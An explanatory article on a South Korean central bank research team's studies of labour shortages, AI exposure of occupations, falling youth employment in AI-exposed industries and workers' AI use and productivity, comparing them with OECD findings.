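The paper proposed bringing in foreign care workers at less than the minimum wage, citing Hong Kong and Singapore as examples, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Increasing Care Service Workforce Shortage, Projected to Reach 1.55 Million by 2042*. Households could hire the workers directly, or the government could extend its work-permit program for foreign workers to more care jobs and set a lower minimum wage for care.

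Critics called low pay for foreign carers a human rights violation, and unions opposed any exception to the minimum wage, as the editorial *Time to bring in foreign caregivers* reported. Rhee Chang-yong, then the Bank's governor, defended difficult reforms by arguing that few easy ones remained. The idea of recruiting abroad came up again at a Bank symposium in 2026, where a professor recommended foreign care workers as a short-term measure, to be followed by investment in care robots and AI, according to Financial News (2026).

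The 77 trillion won estimate supports finding more carers, but the objections to paying them less remain. If foreign carers earn less than South Koreans for the same work, families save money at the expense of people with little bargaining power. A lower minimum wage for everyone in care would avoid pay differences by nationality, but would also let employers pay South Korean carers less. Some of them would probably leave for other jobs, and the country would then need even more workers from abroad.

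## How AI became a research subject

In its pandemic studies, the team treated automation mainly as a threat to mid-skilled jobs in offices, shops and factories. In November 2023, a year after the launch of ChatGPT, Han Ji-woo and Oh published a paper on AI and found that many highly paid graduates were exposed too. The team has since looked for AI's effects in job records and asked workers how they use it.

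### Scoring jobs by their exposure to AI

An AI exposure score measures how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. Han Ji-woo and Oh used a method developed by the economist Michael Webb, according to Central Banking's *Millions of South Korean workers face AI replacement*.

Inventors state in a patent what their technology does, such as diagnosing a disease. Webb extracted such phrases from AI patents and looked for similar ones in descriptions of each occupation's tasks. He scored a task highly when many AI patents described something like it, then combined the task scores into one score for the occupation. Han Ji-woo and Oh converted the occupation scores to the Korean classification of occupations and set a cutoff for high exposure to AI. The occupations above it employed 3.41 million people, or 12% of all workers.

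The total number of exposed jobs depends on the cutoff, because no natural boundary separates them from safe ones. Daum News's *Korea could see 3.41 mn jobs replaced by AI technology* reported that the total could rise to 3.98 million, or 14%, as the technology spreads. The method also gives everyone in an occupation the same score, though two accountants may do quite different work.

Industrial robots and conventional software mostly replaced routine work. AI can also take on analysis and diagnosis, so doctors, accountants, asset managers and lawyers scored highly. But the ranking did not simply follow pay or education. Chemical engineering technicians and power plant operators ranked near the top because AI can use large amounts of data to streamline their work, Asia Economy reported. University professors and clergy scored low.

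Journalists scored low too, which Oh attributed to the interviews and relationships with sources that investigative reporting requires. Their low score may also reflect the age of the technology in the patents. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Korea* treats Webb's index as a measure of "traditional" AI, as distinct from generative AI, which produces text, images and code. A score based on older AI would understate the exposure of people who write for a living.

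Han Ji-woo also estimated the possible effect on jobs, assuming that AI would affect them as software had over the previous two decades. If an occupation ranked 10 percentiles higher for exposure to AI, its share of employment would fall by 7 percentage points and its wages would grow 2 percentage points more slowly. The employment figure probably means a 7% fall in that share, since few occupations account for as much as 7% of all jobs.

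Asia Economy ran a headline saying 3.41 million jobs would "disappear". The study does not support that, because a patent describes what a machine might do, not whether employers will buy the machine or dismiss anyone.

### Adding complementarity

In 2025 Oh, three Bank colleagues and two economists from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) considered jobs' complementarity with AI as well as their exposure to it. Complementarity is how likely AI is to assist workers rather than replace them, given the nature of their job. Without it, a surgeon can look as vulnerable as a bookkeeper. *Transforming the Future* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that exposed jobs with high complementarity could gain from AI, while those with low complementarity are more at risk.

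"Initially, research focused on exposure to identify who would be most adversely affected," Oh said in Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption, Which Jobs Become 'Winners'?*. Oh explained that the new study made allowance for judges and surgeons. Their work is highly exposed to AI, but people will probably continue to do it because society is likely to want human supervision of such important decisions.

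The study found that about half of South Korean workers were in highly exposed occupations: 24% in jobs with high complementarity and 27% in jobs with low complementarity, such as clerical work. The figure was 12% in 2023, but the increase does not measure how quickly AI spread, because the new study's "high exposure" group was much broader. The study replaced Webb's patent-based measure with an index that compares AI's capabilities with the human abilities each occupation needs. University professors, for example, moved from low exposure to high exposure with high complementarity.

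Between 2009 and 2022, 31% of workers who left low-complementarity jobs moved to jobs with higher complementarity, and Oh called raising that share the most important task for policy. Changing jobs may be hardest for older workers. Among people who had lost highly exposed, high-complementarity jobs, 35% of older workers found similar work within a year, compared with 43% of prime-age workers.

The study also estimated how far AI could offset the effect of ageing on the economy. If people of each age and sex kept working at the same rate, the smaller and older workforce would reduce GDP by 16.5% between 2023 and 2050. With AI, the fall would be 5.9%, but only in the most favorable of three scenarios:

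| What AI does, besides replacing some labor | Gain in output from AI | GDP in 2050 compared with 2023, after ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Assists workers | 8.4% | about −9.5% |
| Raises productivity in all jobs | 4.2% | about −13% |
| Both | 12.6% | −5.9% |

The approximate figures come from multiplying the two effects. In the best case, 0.835 × 1.126 gives 0.94, a fall of about 6%, which matches the published result. None of these figures is a forecast of the whole economy, because they leave out new investment and every technology except AI.

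The productivity gains are assumptions of the model, and Chang and colleagues found little sign of them in data on South Korean firms from 2017 to 2022. Firms that used AI were not significantly more productive once the economists accounted for size, age and industry. Only large and long-established firms seemed to benefit. The data end just as ChatGPT appeared, so they don't cover the effects of generative AI since then.

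### Young workers in the pension records

In October 2025, Han Jinsu and Oh moved from studying AI's possible effects to measuring how jobs had changed, using National Pension records. The team extended their analysis in an August 2026 note. Oh led the team and explained the note to the press, but is not a confirmed author. The first set of figures below comes from Asia Economy, and the update comes from Yonhap's *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026).

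| Change in jobs since mid-2022 | To July 2025 | To June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 15–29, all industries | −211,000 | −285,000 |
| Ages 15–29, highly exposed industries | −208,000 | −268,000 |
| Ages 50–59, all industries | +209,000 | +230,000 |
| Ages 50–59, highly exposed industries | +146,000 | +173,000 |
| Ages 15–29, information services | −23.8% | −31.4% |
| Ages 15–29, publishing, including software | −20.4% | −27.4% |
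| Ages 15–29, computer programming | −11.2% | −16.6% |
| Ages 15–29, professional services | −8.8% | −11.6% |

Han and Oh called the pattern "seniority-biased technological change", meaning that a new technology reduces demand for junior staff and increases it for senior staff. They argued that beginners do more of the routine work that people can learn from manuals, which AI handles well, while experienced workers rely more on judgment and on dealing with people. They found no clear effect on wages, perhaps because employers find it easier to stop recruiting than to cut pay.

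A programmer who turns 30 leaves the youth count while keeping the same job, so the count falls whenever firms hire too few young people to replace those who age out. Likewise, some of the growth among people in their 50s comes from workers turning 50.

The highly exposed industries accounted for 99% of the loss in the first study and 94% in the update. These percentages are little evidence that AI was responsible without the share of young workers those industries employed at the start. If the share was 90%, an equal rate of decline in every industry would put 90% of the losses there even if AI had no effect. If it was 50%, an equal rate of decline would put only 142,500 of the update's 285,000 lost jobs there, and the actual 268,000 would be far more than that.

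Chang and colleagues estimate that half of jobs are highly exposed, so a starting share near 50% is plausible. But they classified jobs by occupation rather than industry and included workers of all ages. Young people are more likely than older people to work in exposed jobs, so their starting share could be higher.

Even if youth job losses were clearly concentrated in a few industries, that would not identify the cause. Oh acknowledged in August 2026 that software companies may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then returned to normal. Oh also pointed to employers' long-standing preference for experienced applicants, which the team had studied the year before, and to weaker training within firms. The shrinking youth population also reduces total youth employment, though it would not by itself concentrate the losses in a few industries. "We cannot say that AI is entirely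 behind the reduction in youth employment," Oh told reporters, arguing that AI had sped up an existing decline in opportunities to build a career.

Other figures in the August note fit this account. Young people's share of new hires fell from an average of 36.9% in 2014–2019 to 29.3% in 2024–2026, Asia Economy reported. In highly exposed industries, the number of young people losing their jobs was about a third higher than before the pandemic.

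The evidence on graduates is weaker than some coverage suggested. According to Yonhap's figures, unemployment among young university graduates fell from an average of 8.2% in 2019–2022 to 7.0%, although Asia Economy reported that it had "increased to 7.0%". Unemployment among less educated young people fell further, from 8.0% to 5.4%, so graduates lost ground only relative to them.

### Automation, augmentation and training

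Differences between industries exposed to AI are better evidence of its role than the total number of lost jobs. In the 2025 study, youth employment fell by about 15% in exposed industries with low complementarity and by about 9% in those with high complementarity. It did not fall in health care, education or air transport. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing young workers where it can. But an ageing country also needs more health care, which may explain part of the difference.

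The August 2026 note compared how industries used AI, distinguishing automation, in which AI does a task in place of a person, from augmentation, in which it helps a person do the task. Youth employment fell more where automation was common and less where augmentation was common. Oh concluded that the effect on jobs would depend on how employers used AI, not just on whether they adopted it.

Oh proposed that the government stop subsidizing the hiring of young people and subsidize their training instead. A "career development subsidy" would support professional training and mentoring within firms. Oh also questioned whether the tax system favored spending on technology over spending on people, and so encouraged firms to automate even when productivity barely improved.

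One argument for the proposal is that simple tasks have traditionally served as training. Suh, Oh and Yoon noted in June 2026 that new recruits learn a business by organizing data and drafting standard reports. If AI takes over this work, a firm saves money now but may later have too few people with the judgment to do harder jobs. Suh, Oh and Yoon suggested letting recruits observe, assist with and eventually lead more complex projects, while senior staff use some of the time AI saves them to mentor the recruits.

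A training subsidy would be useful even if AI caused only a small part of the decline, because employers' preference for experienced workers creates the same need for training. The government would have to avoid paying for training that firms would have provided anyway. Hiring subsidies have a similar problem, since some of the money goes to employers who would have hired without it.

Oh did not assume the decline would continue. Young people use AI more than anyone else and adapt to it quickly, so they could eventually gain the most from new jobs and higher productivity. Firms that want experienced staff later also have reason to keep training young people.

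### Why the OECD found no link

The OECD reached a different result in its 2025 study with the Korea Labor Institute. Between 2018 and 2023, occupations more exposed to generative AI did not have significantly lower growth in full-time permanent jobs. But for traditional AI, measured with Webb's index, growth was 5.7% lower for every 10 percentiles of extra exposure. This effect was strongest in manufacturing and among groups that included younger workers.

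The two results conflict less than they seem to. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the OECD's data cover little more than the first year after that, whereas Han Jinsu and Oh followed employment until July 2025. The OECD's main result also combines all ages. If firms hired fewer 25-year-olds and kept more 55-year-olds, total employment in an occupation might not change.

The data differ too. The OECD used employment insurance records, which mostly cover permanent employees but, unlike the pension records, show each person's occupation. It also adjusted for earlier employment trends and for exposure to robots and other software, so its method was better at separating AI from other causes. The pension figures are simple counts without these adjustments.

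A finding of "no significant link" does not rule out an effect. The OECD's best estimate was that being 10 percentiles more exposed to generative AI went with 4.6% higher employment, but the margin of error also allows for a fall of about 3%. The result for traditional AI was also uncertain and appeared only after the economists adjusted for robots and other factors.

More recent research has not settled the question. The OECD (2026) concluded that its evidence did not show that AI was responsible for the decline in young people's job prospects, which began before chatbots spread. In February 2026 South Korea's National Assembly Budget Office found that hiring of young people had fallen in routine clerical jobs but risen in highly skilled professions, according to Financial News' *Job Upheaval Triggered by AI, Flexibility Needed to Boost Market Resilience* (2026). This finding is hard to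 reconcile with the idea that AI harms young graduates in general.

The Bank's regional research team, by contrast, found a divide by age. *AI가 만든 일자리 25만개⋯신입사원 몫은 줄었다* (홍, 2026) reported that occupations highly exposed to generative AI gained 247,000 jobs over three years, but the number of people in their 20s working in them fell. The team grouped workers by occupation, as the OECD did, so the decline among young people is not limited to studies that group workers by industry. The team partly blamed universities for teaching knowledge at the expense of practical skills.

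### Asking workers how they use AI

In *Labor Market and Job Mobility of AI Professionals*, Suh, Han and Oh (2025) used online profiles based on LinkedIn to identify about 57,000 workers with AI skills in 2024. The profiles omit people who do not post their careers online, and provide little information about the much larger number who use AI without being specialists.

The Research Department's household survey of May and June 2025 covered 5,512 workers. In *Rapid Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Its Productivity Effects*, Kim, Oh and Suh (2025) reported that 51.8% of these workers said they used generative AI in their jobs. In June 2026, Suh, Oh and Yoon used the same survey to examine productivity. They found that AI users saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week.

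If workers used all of that time to produce more, the economy's productivity would rise by about 1.0%. One rough way to get this figure is to multiply the time saved (3.8%) by the share of workers using AI (51.8%) and labor's share of national income (about 52%). The authors called 1.0% an upper limit because workers may spend the time on something else.

Workers who saved more time with AI did not report a larger increase in the work they completed, and the correlation between the two was zero. This does not prove that AI left output unchanged, because the correlation would also be close to zero if AI helped everyone do 5% more work regardless of the time they saved. Workers also estimated both figures themselves, and few people can say accurately how much longer a task would have taken without AI.

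Saved time was more closely linked to extra output among the self-employed, professionals and heavy users of AI. Self-employed people can rearrange their own work and keep what they earn from doing more, while an employee who finishes early may have no reason to ask for another task. Only 9.6% of firms had adopted AI, far below the share of workers using it, which suggests that many employees were using it while their employers organized work as before.

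Seoul Shinmun reported that Oh's talk at the Seoul Future Conference in October 2026 had the same title as the June note on productivity. In November, the Bank published a larger survey. It surveyed 16,342 workers aged 18 to 64 in August and September, according to *Korean workers embrace AI, but productivity gains remain elusive* (Lee, 2026). *한국, AI 업무활용률 ‘최고’… 66.5%로 美 43% 등 앞서* (송, 2026) attributed the report to Oh's team, though Oh is not a confirmed author.

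The share of South Korean workers using generative AI in their jobs had risen to 66.5%. IANS's *AI usage spreads rapidly in S. Korea but productivity gains remain limited* (2026) reported that users spent 8 hours a week with it, up from 5.9 the year before, and that 28.4% paid for a subscription. For comparison, the Bank put use at 43% in the United States and an average of 33.7% in six European countries, according to 김's *AI 썼더니 업무시간 주당 3.7시간 아껴…생산성은 과연 올라갔을까* (2026). Those figures come from separate research, so differences in timing and questions may explain part of South Korea's lead.

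Users now saved 9.2% of their working time, more than twice as much as in 2025. Many said they spent it on their main tasks or on additional work, but the time saved was still only weakly linked to the amount or quality of work they completed. One possible reason, Seoul Shinmun reported, is that people used AI more for less important tasks than for their core work. Suh, Oh and Yoon had suggested in June that a report written in half the time may still wait just as long for a manager's approval.
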